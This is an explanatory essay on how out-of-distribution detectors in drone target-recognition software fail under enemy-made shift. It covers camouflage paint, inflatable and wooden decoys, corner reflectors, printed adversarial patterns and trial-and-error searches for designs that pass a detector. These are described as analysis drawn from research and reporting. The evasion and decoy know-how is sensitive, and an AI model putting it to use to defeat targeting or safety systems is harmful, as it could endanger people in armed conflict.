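# Distribution shift caused by an enemy: decoys, camouflage and changing countermeasures against machine target recognition

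## Distribution shift and the detectors meant to notice it

In June 2026, pictures emerged of Russian military trucks in Ukraine painted with zebra stripes. In RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, explained that the paint pushes the vehicles "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resemble the images engineers used to train the recognition software in Ukrainian drones.

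Target-recognition software of this kind assigns a camera image, thermal picture or radar return to one of a fixed list of classes, such as tank, truck and bus. It is usually a neural network, which engineers adjust until its answers match the labels on a large set of example images, the training data. Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Most of it is natural shift, which comes from changes that nobody designed to defeat the model, such as new weather, places, cameras or kinds of object. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, recall the fatal crash of May 2016 in Florida, in which a Tesla's vision software classified the white side of a trailer as bright sky. The stripes on the trucks are engineered shift, which an opponent creates to make the model fail.

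An ordinary classifier assigns every image to one of its known classes, often with high reported confidence. Engineers therefore add an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, a rule that scores how familiar an input is and flags those below a threshold. In a weapon, such a flag could stop an attack until a human has looked again. Researchers mostly validate these detectors on natural shift, and how well good results predict performance against an enemy depends on what the tests measure.

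### Three ways the data can change

Write $x$ for an input and $y$ for its class. The training data are a sample from a joint distribution that factors into two parts,

$$P(x,y)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y),$$

the frequency of each class and the range of appearances within it. Either part can change, and so can the list of classes itself.

When appearance changes, the class stays the same but $P(x\mid y)$ shifts. A tank under snow is still a tank, but it differs from the training examples if they all showed tanks in summer grass. Karunanayake and colleagues call this covariate shift, and they include everything from a new drawing style or region to adversarial perturbations, which are tiny changes to an image computed to fool a particular network. The zebra-striped truck is another example of covariate shift.

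When a new class of object appears, the model has no correct label to choose. If its only options are truck and tank, it will label a type of rocket launcher that entered service after engineers collected the training data as one or the other. In a more troubling example, Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Military Academy told RFE/RL that a model trained on military buses should not extend the label to school buses. This problem is called semantic shift, and most research on OOD detection concerns it.

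The frequencies of known classes can also change while every vehicle looks the same. Suppose a model labels 95% of military trucks and 5% of civilian trucks as military. Near the front, where half the trucks are military, 95% of the trucks it labels military really are. On a supply road in the rear, where one truck in twenty is military, that figure falls to 50%. An OOD detector that scores one image at a time would miss this change, because each truck looks familiar on its own. The change can be detected only by counting over many images.

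In practice, the forms of distribution shift occur together. When a camera is moved to a new valley, the light, the background and the mix of passing vehicles all change.

### How benchmarks produce natural shift

Researchers get natural shift for their tests by collecting it, simulating it, or borrowing pictures of things the model was not meant to recognise. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) uses collected shift. It adapts ten data sets from working scientists and splits them so that the test data differ from the training data as they would in real deployments. One data set contains microscope images from five hospitals for detecting tumour tissue, with no training images from the test hospital. Another contains 203,029 wildlife photographs from 323 automatic cameras, with separate cameras for training and testing. Light, angle, vegetation and the relative numbers of each animal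 differ between cameras, so the animals' appearance and frequency shift at the same time.

The WILDS data set closest to a military task consists of satellite images with 62 categories of building and land use. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later, and a model's score is its accuracy in the region of the world where it does worst. In Koh and colleagues' example, a model correctly labelled 55.3% of the test images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa, which had far fewer training images.

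Koh and colleagues included only shifts that substantially reduced the model's accuracy. They examined others, such as road scenes from different locations, but left them out because performance did not drop appreciably. A model can therefore still be right on unfamiliar data, which matters when a detector has to decide whether to interrupt it.

ImageNet-C is simulated. Its starting point is ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in a thousand classes. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took its validation photographs and degraded them by program in 15 ways, including several kinds of noise and blur, snow, frost, fog and heavy image compression, each at five levels of severity. They ask researchers to test on these images and not to train on them. What they measure is an average,

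$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[P\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\big],$$

the chance that the classifier $f$ still gives the right label $y$ after a corruption $c$ drawn from the set $C$. Ideally the weights in that average approximate how often each corruption occurs in the world. Nobody weighted the fog by its usefulness to an enemy, and Hendrycks and Dietterich say plainly that they do not measure worst-case, adversarial changes. Even so, the corruptions erased part of what looked like progress. On clean photographs ResNet-50, a standard network, made 55% as many errors as the older AlexNet. On the corrupted ones its errors averaged 77% of AlexNet's.

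The usual benchmark for new classes is OpenOOD, which tests detectors, whereas the other two benchmarks test classifiers. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives a classifier test images from its own classes, mixed with images from data sets that share no class with them, and tests whether a detector can tell the two apart. The unfamiliar images are divided into near and far groups. For a classifier of ten everyday categories such as airplane, bird and truck, the near group contains photographs of other objects, such as bottles and apples, and the far group contains handwritten digits, house numbers, surface textures and scenery. With ImageNet's thousand classes, the researchers could not separate near from far by meaning, so they classed as near the data sets on which existing detectors do worse.

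The shift in all three benchmarks is fixed in advance, so nothing in them reacts to the detector being tested. The snow in ImageNet-C does not get heavier when a new detector copes with it, and no one moves a wildlife camera to a spot where the detector is weak. Keeping the shift fixed lets laboratories compare results, which is what a benchmark is for.

### From image to flag

For example, the input $x$ might be a cropped image of a vehicle from a drone's camera. The network processes the image layer by layer, and its second-to-last layer outputs a list of numbers $h(x)$, called features. From these the network computes one raw score per class, the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$, and picks the class with the highest logit. The OOD detector reduces the same features or logits to a single familiarity score $S(x)$ and flags the input if the score falls below a threshold $\tau$.

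Engineers set $\tau$ on familiar data, typically at the value that 95% of familiar images exceed, which means the detector wrongly flags one familiar image in twenty. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, note that such detectors can be added to a finished network without retraining it and need no examples of the unfamiliar. The second advantage is useful because engineers cannot photograph objects they have not thought of.

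What varies from detector to detector is $S$. The oldest choice still in wide use is the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed in the work that, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), also coined the term "out-of-distribution detection". The softmax function turns logits into positive numbers that add up to one, and the score is the largest of them:

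$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x)=\max_k \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}.$$

The probability a network assigns to its chosen class is a poor measure of confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and it classified the noise as some digit with 91% probability on average. But most real digits scored even higher, and a detector needs only that difference to separate them from noise.

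Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replaced the softmax with a quantity called free energy,

$$E(x)=-T\log\sum_{k} e^{z_k/T},$$

where $T$ is a constant usually set to 1. Training tends to push the energy of familiar inputs down, so the familiarity score is $-E(x)$. The gain over the softmax, as *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) explains in a study of plant-disease recognition, is that softmax normalisation discards the absolute size of the logits and energy keeps it.

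The Mahalanobis score of Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, goes back a layer, to the features. From the training data one computes the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, which records how much the features ordinarily vary around those averages. The score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class average, measured in units of that ordinary variation:

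$$S_{\text{Mah}}(x)=\max_c\,-\big(h(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(h(x)-\mu_c\big).$$

A small invented case shows how the three scores can disagree. A network knows tank, truck and bus. For an ordinary truck its logits, in that order, are 2, 9 and 3. For an unfamiliar vehicle they are −4, 3 and −3, each exactly six lower. The network answers "truck" both times. The maximum softmax probability for the ordinary truck is

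$$\frac{e^{9}}{e^{2}+e^{9}+e^{3}}=\frac{8103.1}{8130.6}=0.997,$$

and for the unfamiliar vehicle $e^{3}/(e^{-4}+e^{3}+e^{-3})=20.09/20.15$, which is again 0.997. The two values are identical because only the differences between logits enter the softmax. The negative energies are $\log 8130.6=9.00$ and $\log 20.15=3.00$.

The Mahalanobis example uses a network with just two features. The class averages are (0, 4) for tank, (4, 0) for truck and (6, 3) for bus, and the features vary independently with variances 1 and 0.25. The ordinary truck lies at (4.5, 0.5), so its squared distance from the truck average is $0.5^2/1+0.5^2/0.25=1.25$. The unfamiliar vehicle lies at (1.5, −1). It is also nearest to the truck average, at a squared distance of $2.5^2/1+1^2/0.25=10.25$. If the features follow the bell-shaped distribution that Lee and colleagues assume, 95% of familiar vehicles lie within a squared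 distance of 5.99 from their class average, so the threshold is set at 5.99. The other two thresholds in the table are assumed.

| Score | Ordinary truck | Unfamiliar vehicle | Threshold | Unfamiliar vehicle flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.95 | no |
| Negative energy | 9.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 | yes |
| Mahalanobis | −1.25 | −10.25 | −5.99 | yes |

Real images rarely get identical softmax scores, but Liu and colleagues show two that come close. A network trained on the ten everyday categories gave one of its own test images a softmax score of 1.0 and a photograph of a house number 0.99. Their negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

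### Reading AUROC and FPR95

Single pairs prove little, so researchers summarise a detector over thousands of images. The usual summary is the AUROC (the area under a curve called the receiver operating characteristic). It equals the probability that the detector scores a random familiar input as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one:

$$\text{AUROC}=P\big(S(x_{\text{in}})>S(x_{\text{out}})\big).$$

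AUROC is 50% for random guessing and 100% for a perfect detector. It doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but anyone using a detector has to choose a threshold. FPR95 sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then measures the share of unfamiliar inputs it wrongly accepts as familiar.

Liu and colleagues tested the maximum softmax probability with the ten everyday categories as the familiar images and house numbers as the unfamiliar ones. The AUROC was 91.89%, meaning that a randomly chosen everyday photograph scored higher than a randomly chosen house number about 92 times in 100. The FPR95 was 48.49%, meaning that a threshold that passed 95 of every 100 everyday photographs also passed about 48 of every 100 house numbers. The energy score improved the FPR95 to 35.59% but lowered the AUROC to 90.96%, so the better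 detector can depend on which measure is used.

Papers also differ on which inputs they call "positive". Liu and colleagues use the term for familiar inputs, while Zhang and colleagues use it for unfamiliar ones. Zhang and colleagues' FPR@95 has nearly the same name as Liu and colleagues' figure, but it is the share of *familiar* inputs flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. A reader who compares numbers across papers without checking the definitions will compare two different kinds of error.

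How well the three scores perform depends heavily on the test. Lee and colleagues reported an AUROC of 99.14% for the Mahalanobis score, with all their refinements, on the same pairing of everyday categories and house numbers. Zhang and colleagues tested it under common rules with ImageNet as the familiar data and got 74.25% on far classes and 55.44% on near ones, the latter little better than chance. They also point out that Lee and colleagues, like several other groups at the time, had tuned their detector on samples from the test data. In the same comparison, the maximum softmax probability reached 85.23% on far classes and 76.02% on near ones, and the energy score reached 89.47% and 75.89%. Energy therefore outperformed maximum softmax only on the far classes, where the task is easier.

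Newer detectors have raised the far figures above 95% but improved the near ones much less. A more accurate classifier does not always improve detection either. Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network, all trained on ImageNet with different recipes, using eight unfamiliar data sets. Detection improved with classification accuracy up to the level of the standard recipe and then declined slightly, and no detector was best in every case. The ranking changed this much when only the training recipe varied, so a single published AUROC is weak evidence about any other model, let alone about other images.

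### From flag to halt

A detector's flag does not stop anything by itself. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), who study detectors under deliberate attack in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, note that a flag may trigger a warning or a call for human intervention. Karunanayake and colleagues write that a self-driving car should alert the driver and hand over control when the scene is unfamiliar.

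A halt trigger applies the same arrangement to a weapon. A condition, such as a flag from an OOD detector, stops an engagement until a human authorises it again. According to RFE/RL, the operator of the Hornet, an American-made attack drone used by Ukraine, chooses an object, which the software may have pointed out, and the drone then flies at it without further instruction. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strike. But that authorisation rests on what the operator saw when choosing the object. With a halt trigger, the detector would score each new image during the approach, and a flag would make the drone break off until the operator authorised the strike again.

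Someone has to decide how many images must be flagged before a target is treated as unfamiliar. If the threshold passes 95% of familiar images, and the scores of ten images are independent, the chance of at least one flag on an ordinary target is $1-0.95^{10}$, or 40%. Requiring at least three flags out of ten lowers the chance of a false alarm to about 1%. But successive video frames are far from independent. An odd shadow across a truck will appear in all ten frames, so the real false alarm rate under the stricter rule is probably higher than 1%. The stricter rule also uses up part of the approach, because the system has to wait for a third flag.

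The trigger can go wrong in two ways. A missed alarm occurs when an input should have set it off but did not, and the likely result is a strike on something the model has misrecognised. A false halt interrupts an engagement in which the model was recognising the target correctly, which wastes time and perhaps loses the target. Raising the threshold $\tau$ turns some missed alarms into halts but adds false halts, and lowering it does the reverse. The AUROC does not determine where to set $\tau$.

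The two errors also differ from the ones a benchmark counts. The detector measures familiarity, but the system is supposed to halt when the model is wrong. Suppose a zebra-striped truck gets a low familiarity score and is flagged. The flag causes a false halt if the network still outputs "truck", but the halt is what the designers wanted if the network outputs "bus".

Zhang and colleagues come close to measuring this. In their full-spectrum test, they add corrupted and restyled photographs of known classes to the set of familiar images, reasoning that a blurred dog is still a dog. Most detectors lost more than ten points of AUROC on near classes. For maximum softmax probability, AUROC fell from 76.02% to 60.79%. The researchers conclude that existing detectors are likely to flag known objects merely because they look different. This suggests that a weapon using such a detector would make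 many false halts in bad weather. However, the classifier got only 54.35% of the enlarged familiar set right. The benchmark counts a flag on a misclassified image as a detector error, but in an engagement that halt would be useful.

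## What changes when an opponent chooses the shift

Suppose an OOD detector flags 950 of 1,000 test images showing vehicles that engineers left out of the training data. This 95% detection rate is an average over those images. It is a fair estimate of performance in the field as long as unfamiliar vehicles appear there in about the same mix, but an opponent has no reason to keep to that mix. If only one kind of cover gets past the detector, the opponent will soon put it on every truck.

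### The average and the minimum

Let a case $a$ be an object in some condition, such as a bus in fog, a truck under a net or an inflatable launcher in a field. A camera can catch it from many angles and distances, so each case has its own distribution of images, $Q_a$. With the familiarity score $S$ and threshold $\tau$ as before, the detection rate for a case is the share of its images that the detector flags:

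$$d(a)=P_{x\sim Q_a}\big(S(x)<\tau\big).$$

A test on natural shift draws its cases from a fixed distribution $N$ and estimates

$$D_{\text{natural}}=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim N}\big[d(a)\big].$$

Now let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of cases that an opponent can build, can afford and has a use for. The opponent will want the one that the detector flags least often, so the rate that counts is

$$D_{\text{opponent}}=\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}} d(a).$$

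*Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) draws a similar contrast for single images. Its standard formula averages the detector's errors over a test set. Its robust formula does the same, but counts the worst result for each image over a set of small changes that leave the image's meaning intact. This imagined opponent is stronger than a real one because it can tailor a new change to every image, whereas a crew paints a truck once and the drone may then come from any side. It is also weaker, because it has to start from a randomly drawn image and can barely alter it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) looked for a real system whose attackers would need changes too small to notice, and found no compelling example. Spammers, for example, write their messages from scratch and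 only have to keep the advertisement in.

If the opponent can reproduce every case in the natural test, all of those cases belong to $\mathcal{A}$. The lowest rate in a set cannot exceed the average over part of it, so

$$D_{\text{opponent}}\le D_{\text{natural}}.$$

The detection rate on natural cases is therefore an upper limit on the detection rate against this opponent's best design, but it sets no lower limit. A detector that flags 60% of natural cases will flag at most 60% of what the opponent shows it, and one that flags 95% may still flag none.

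In the simplest attack, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker alters nothing and hopes that the model gets an ordinary input wrong. As an illustration, they collected pictures posted online by users of a phone app for recognising hot dogs. These users had fooled the app with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume, presumably without any expertise in machine learning. Even a very low error rate may give little protection. On one synthetic data set, an attacker could reliably find errors even when the model made fewer than one error per hundred million ordinary test inputs, although nobody has shown that error rate and vulnerability to attack are as tightly linked for real images.

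The inequality can fail if the natural test includes cases that the opponent cannot reproduce. Suppose a detector flags 90% of images in nine equally common cases and 10% in a tenth, where a fault in the drone's own sensor spoils the images. The average is 82%, but an opponent who cannot cause the fault, and has nothing better than the other nine cases, is detected 90% of the time. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study of military systems, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) think it unlikely that an adversary could inject noise directly into a remote sensor, so the example is realistic in this respect. The inequality holds again if the average covers only the nine reproducible cases. Weather is harder to classify, because an opponent cannot create fog but can delay a convoy until there is some.

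How much weight the minimum deserves also depends on how often an opponent is at work. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of Gilmer and colleagues' paper, sets out a separate view in it: researchers should approximate the conditions of use, in which an attacker is neither always absent nor always present. If a share $p$ of the unfamiliar cases comes from the opponent, the expected detection rate is

$$(1-p)\,D_{\text{natural}}+p\,D_{\text{opponent}}.$$

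In the comparison Goodfellow cites, hardening a model against one kind of attack was worth the loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. On a battlefield that share is presumably far higher, though below 100%, since some unfamiliar vehicles are simply new.

### Searching for a design that passes

A detection rate of 95% gives an opponent one chance in twenty per attempt. Suppose the detector always flags 95% of unfamiliar designs and always passes the other 5%. The chance that at least one of 45 independent designs passes is

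$$1-0.95^{45}\approx 0.90.$$

The opponent can then scrap the other 44 designs and issue only the one that evades the detector. The detector still flags 95% of unfamiliar designs in the laboratory but none of those in the field.

A better detector makes the opponent's search longer but doesn't end it. For the same 90% chance of success, the opponent must try 230 designs if 1% of them pass, and about 2,300 if 0.1% do. Trying 230 designs is hard with full-size vehicles that someone must build and expose to drones, but easy with pictures on a computer that runs a similar model.

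The calculation assumes that the designs are independent. Forty-five nets from one workshop probably share a fabric and a cut, and the detector may flag them all for the same reason. If they are nine variants of each of five ideas, and all the variants of an idea succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one works drops to $1-0.95^5$, or 23%. But an opponent who learns from each failure can do better than independent guessing.

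It assumes feedback as well. An opponent who cannot tell which designs passed has nothing to select on. From the ground, a drone that breaks off because of a flag may look much like one that lost its radio link. Say an observer reads the outcome correctly 80% of the time. A design that appears to pass once has really passed with probability

$$\frac{0.05\times0.8}{0.05\times0.8+0.95\times0.2}\approx 0.17.$$

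If the observer's mistakes are independent, the probability is 77% after three trials that all look like passes. With poor feedback, the opponent needs more time and equipment, but the search is still possible.

Finally, the winning design has to work from every angle. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues calculate that even if a pattern on a moving vehicle fooled a video recognition model 99% of the time, the model would still identify the vehicle correctly once every 3.3 seconds, often enough for software to track it. A design meant to evade an OOD detector has the same problem, because it must keep the number of flags during an approach below the number that triggers a halt. But successive frames are not independent, so some approaches might produce no flags at all.

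### Three aims and the errors they exploit

So far "passing" has meant that the detector accepts an image. Whether acceptance is what the opponent wants depends on the opponent's aim.

A decoy is a false object meant to look like a target. It works only if the recognition model gives it the target's label and the detector accepts the image. The decoy therefore exploits a missed alarm.

Someone who disguises a real target wants to keep it from being recognized, and a failure of either the model or the detector is enough. If the model labels a truck as a bus and the detector accepts the image, the opponent has exploited a missed alarm. If the detector flags the image, the strike is at least delayed. As with the zebra-striped truck, the flag is a false halt only if the model still labeled the truck correctly, but the truck's crew gains time either way.

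An opponent can also try to make the whole scene look strange, for instance with smoke or odd markings on the ground. The opponent then needs only a low familiarity score, whatever label the model gives the target. If that label is correct, the error is again a false halt.

| Opponent's aim | Label the opponent needs | Detector result the opponent needs | Error exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| False object looks like a target | target | accepted | missed alarm |
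| Target stops looking like one | anything else | accepted | missed alarm |
| | any | flagged | false halt, if the model's label was right |
| Scene looks strange | any | flagged | false halt, if the model's label was right |

Adding a detector to a weapon therefore makes decoys harder to build, because they have to satisfy two conditions. It also gives the crew of a disguised truck a second way to succeed. Raising the threshold $\tau$ strengthens both effects. How much the second effect matters depends on how quickly an operator can review the image and reauthorise the strike.

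A detection rate on its own therefore also measures only resistance to missed alarms. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with road signs. In what they call an outlier attack, the detector accepts a slightly altered mailbox as familiar and the classifier labels it a stop sign. In an inlier attack, the detector rejects a slightly altered but genuine stop sign. A detector hardened against only one of these attacks may be highly vulnerable to the other. According to Chen and colleagues, earlier work on attacked detectors dealt mainly with altered unfamiliar images, and theirs was the first to consider altered familiar ones.

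### Games with an opponent who reacts

The minimum over $\mathcal{A}$ is calculated for a fixed detector, but in a long war engineers retrain the detector, the opponent responds, and the engineers retrain it again. Computer scientists have studied this kind of exchange as a game since at least 2004, mostly with spam filters and credit scoring in mind. Their models differ in who moves first and what each side knows.

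Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, begin with a spam filter built on the assumption that nobody tampers with the data. The spammer, who knows every parameter of the filter, then looks for the lowest-cost changes that will get a message through, and makes them if they cost less than getting through is worth. The defender then adjusts the filter, knowing the spammer's costs and assuming that the spammer has played the best move. Dalvi and colleagues list camouflage against aerial surveillance among the problems of this kind. They explain that the usual methods for data that drift over time do not solve these problems, because those methods do not account for changes that depend on the classifier.

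In one experiment, the original filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages. Once the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, it missed all 481. A filter that took the spammer's best move into account missed 93, a full recovery. When the spammer had to preserve the message and could only swap words for synonyms, the recovery was partial: the original filter missed 408 messages and the revised one 164. Both recoveries depend on the defender knowing exactly which changes the spammer can easily make.

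Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game with added words for many rounds, and the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Words that looked innocent in one round became suspicious once spam was full of them, so the spammer dropped them, and then they looked innocent again.

An opponent seldom knows every parameter of a classifier. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek call it unrealistic to assume such knowledge and study how an attacker can learn enough about a classifier to defeat it. They give efficient methods for simple linear classifiers and demonstrate them on spam data.

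In *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (2009), Brückner and Scheffer model a game in which both sides move at the same time, with interests that conflict but need not be exact opposites. Under certain conditions the game has a single Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side can do better by changing only its own. In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (2011), they warn against relying on this equilibrium, because the defender may do arbitrarily badly if the opponent plays irrationally, if there are several equilibria, or if the opponent can probe the model before acting. They instead use a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to a model and the opponent sees it before choosing whatever data minimise the opponent's own costs.

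That last phrase distinguishes their game from the minimum above. A fraudster wants money and does not care about maximizing the filter's error, so a defender who plans for the worst conceivable data may be too pessimistic. In war the two sides' interests are closer to opposite, but a transport unit still wants its trucks to arrive, so it will not choose a disguise that blocks the driver's view.

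Economists' examples of gaming follow the same order of moves. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) calls the players Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier, and Contestant, who knows it, may alter the input before Jury classifies it. Both know how much each alteration reduces Contestant's payoff. Moving from rejection to acceptance adds 2 to that payoff, so Contestant will make the move if the alteration takes away less than 2. Suppose Jury's classifier spares vehicles that score at least 5 for civilian appearance, and each added point reduces the payoff by 0.5. Any vehicle that starts above 1 can then reach 5 for a loss of less than 2. If Jury raises the threshold to 9, only vehicles that start above 5 can reach it within that limit, and those are the ones Jury wanted to spare.

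But a genuine civilian bus scoring 6 now has to improve its score too. Hardt and colleagues assume that everyone being classified reacts to the classifier, which is plausible for loan applicants and much less so for bus drivers near a front line. Dalvi and colleagues instead assume that innocent senders change nothing. The efficient methods also depend on a special form of cost. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that, under this form, changing between any two inputs must be free in at least one direction. Hardt and colleagues proved that finding even a nearly optimal classifier is computationally intractable for general costs. They do not consider secrecy a robust solution, because details leak and outsiders can often infer a classifier from its decisions.

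The most general of these models does without the opponent's costs. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that follows when someone deploys a model with parameters $\theta$. The model still comes first. The defender need not know how the data will react, but the same model must always produce the same reaction. Retraining then follows the rule

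$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, a measure of the model's error on an example $z$. Each new model is the best one for the data that the previous model provoked.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that this process settles down if $\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$. Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data move for each unit of change in the parameters, $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards away from its minimum, and $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. The opponent must therefore react weakly enough to changes in the model. If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In their simplest example, the model is a single number between 0 and 1, and the outcome it should predict is 1 when that number is below one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates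 between 1 and 0 for ever. An army could create the same cycle by covering its trucks with nets when the enemy's drones are good at recognising bare ones, and removing the nets after the drones' next update.

The theorem gives the makers of such drones little assurance. A neural network's loss generally lacks the simple bowl shape that the theorem requires, and an opponent's change from bare trucks to netted ones is abrupt. Armies also remember earlier deployments, so deploying an old model again may provoke a different reaction from the first.

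*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that which side moves first depends on which side updates faster. If engineers retrain a spam filter every couple of hours and spammers change their messages once a week, a spammer gains nothing by defeating the current filter and has to plan for the next one. The spammers then move first, and the engineers respond. This result assumes a large gap in speed and a defender who can tell how fast the opponent adapts. Where it holds, a short retraining lag (the time from a countermeasure's first appearance to the fielding of a model trained on it) changes what the opponent can exploit.

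Gilmer and colleagues note that moving second gives the defender a large advantage, because the defender can collect samples of the attack and train on them. The RAND researchers saw this with corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that show up as bright spots on radar. They trained a model to find and identify vehicles in radar images, and it scored 57% on a standard measure of accuracy. Simulated reflectors on the vehicles cut the score to 32%. After the researchers retrained the model on images with reflectors, it scored 56%. They did not test what would happen if the opponent then tried something else.

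### What holds a real opponent back

The minimum over $\mathcal{A}$ assumes that the opponent finds the best available design. Lacking access to the model makes this harder, but perhaps only slightly. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues trained a simple network that classified 73% of everyday pictures correctly. An attacker with full knowledge of the network could alter the pictures to cut its accuracy to 8%, a drop of 65 percentage points. An attacker who had to collect separate training data, and guessed the network's design wrongly, still cut it to 18%, a drop of 55 points.

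Physical conditions were a much greater obstacle. The same researchers, with complete knowledge of three recognition models, designed printed patterns to stop them from finding a Jeep in drone video. When they pasted the patterns into the images digitally, detection fell to nearly zero. When they attached printed versions to the Jeep or laid them along its route, the effect depended heavily on the drone's height and disappeared above about 100 feet, where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. An opponent also cannot choose the angle from which the drone films. For aircraft that watch from much greater distances, the researchers estimate that the patterns would have to be at least the size of football fields, too large for anything that moves.

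RAND's researchers concluded that an opponent who wants to hide something will often have cheaper and more effective means than patterns computed against a neural network. Gilmer and colleagues had made a similar point about self-driving cars, noting that a vandal can knock over a stop sign instead of designing a subtle sticker for it. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) adds that ordinary cyberattacks on an AI system are often more practical than mathematical ones for attackers who have already broken into the defender's computers.

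These limits remove some of the most exotic members of $\mathcal{A}$, but leave the nets, paint and dummies that armies already know how to make and that require no access to the model. RAND also tested only attempts to hide objects and left decoys for later work. Its experiments concerned surveillance from a distance, whereas an attack drone flies all the way to its target, so the last part of its approach is within the 100 feet at which the printed patterns did work.

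## Decoys that resemble real targets

A decoy only has to match a real target in the features that the enemy's sensors record. If a drone's camera cannot resolve anything smaller than 20 centimetres, a wooden launcher needs the outline, proportions and shadow of a real one, but no bolts or hinges. Blur, which made RAND's printed patterns useless from higher up, helps a decoy by hiding its missing details, at least until the drone comes closer.

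### What each sensor records

To fool an ordinary camera, a decoy imitates the target's shape and colour. A thermal imager records the infrared radiation that objects give off, so warm parts look bright. A truck that has just stopped has a hot engine and exhaust, whereas an inflatable copy is about as warm as the air around it. Many inflatable decoys therefore contain heat sources, according to a report by the British military broadcaster BFBS Forces News cited in *How This 100-Year-Old War Trick Is Outsmarting Russian Drones in Ukraine* (Litnarovych, 2026). Heat is harder to imitate over a whole day than in a single picture, because a vehicle made of tonnes of steel warms and cools slowly, while thin fabric soon follows the air temperature.

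Radar sends out radio waves and measures the echo. The echo's strength depends on an object's shape and material as well as its size, so a small object with a good reflector can return as strong an echo as a large one. The corner reflectors in RAND's simulations work this way, as does the Luneburg lens, a ball that focuses radar waves arriving from a wide range of angles and sends them back towards the radar.

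A radio direction finder measures the bearing of a transmission, and bearings from two places cross at the transmitter. A decoy for it must also transmit, and what it sends and when must be convincing. On the night of 5 January 2025, Édouard Maurin radioed for help from a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk, pretending to be in a trench that the Russians might already have taken. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an unarmed third person leaving a bunker to check the trench. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) concludes that the Russians had intercepted the call and that their reaction revealed who held the position.

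A decoy that looks real to one sensor may not look real to another. The Chinese company Gauss advertises inflatables that copy the appearance, heat and radio-frequency signature of real equipment. It also advertises inflatable hangars and shelters with a heat signature, which suggest that something valuable is inside. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Chinese Inflatable Mock-Ups of Military Equipment to Distract Ukrainian Strikes* (2026) relays these descriptions from The Telegraph, and they are the seller's claims rather than test results.

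### Wood, rubber and mannequins

Ukraine protects its Patriot air defence systems with copies made of painted wood, metal and parts of broken equipment. Trevor Alexander and Christopher Burlison, two US Army air defence officers writing for the Modern War Institute in 2026, call these copies "medium fidelity", which is good enough because jamming and air defences force Russia to rely on cheap reconnaissance drones with low-resolution video. A team stays near each decoy to move the fake radar and launchers, and its presence after a strike helps convince the Russians that they hit something real. The real Patriot units also limit their radio and radar emissions, which makes them more like the decoys and makes a silent decoy more plausible.

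Russian officials had claimed the destruction of at least five Patriot systems by May 2025, and they claimed as many as five more later that year. Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October 2025 and still had some in service. Alexander and Burlison take the mismatch as evidence that the decoys work, but it could also come from exaggerated claims, and the totals alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

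A video released by Russia gives more direct evidence. It shows a drone striking an inflatable decoy that resembles an American M270 rocket launcher. Viktor Talanov, a former maker of bouncy castles, designed the decoy. He told Forces News that a decoy is useful even when the drone's operator suspects it, because doubt slows the decision, especially if crews keep moving the decoys. Much of this account comes from Talanov, who has an interest in the decoy's reputation.

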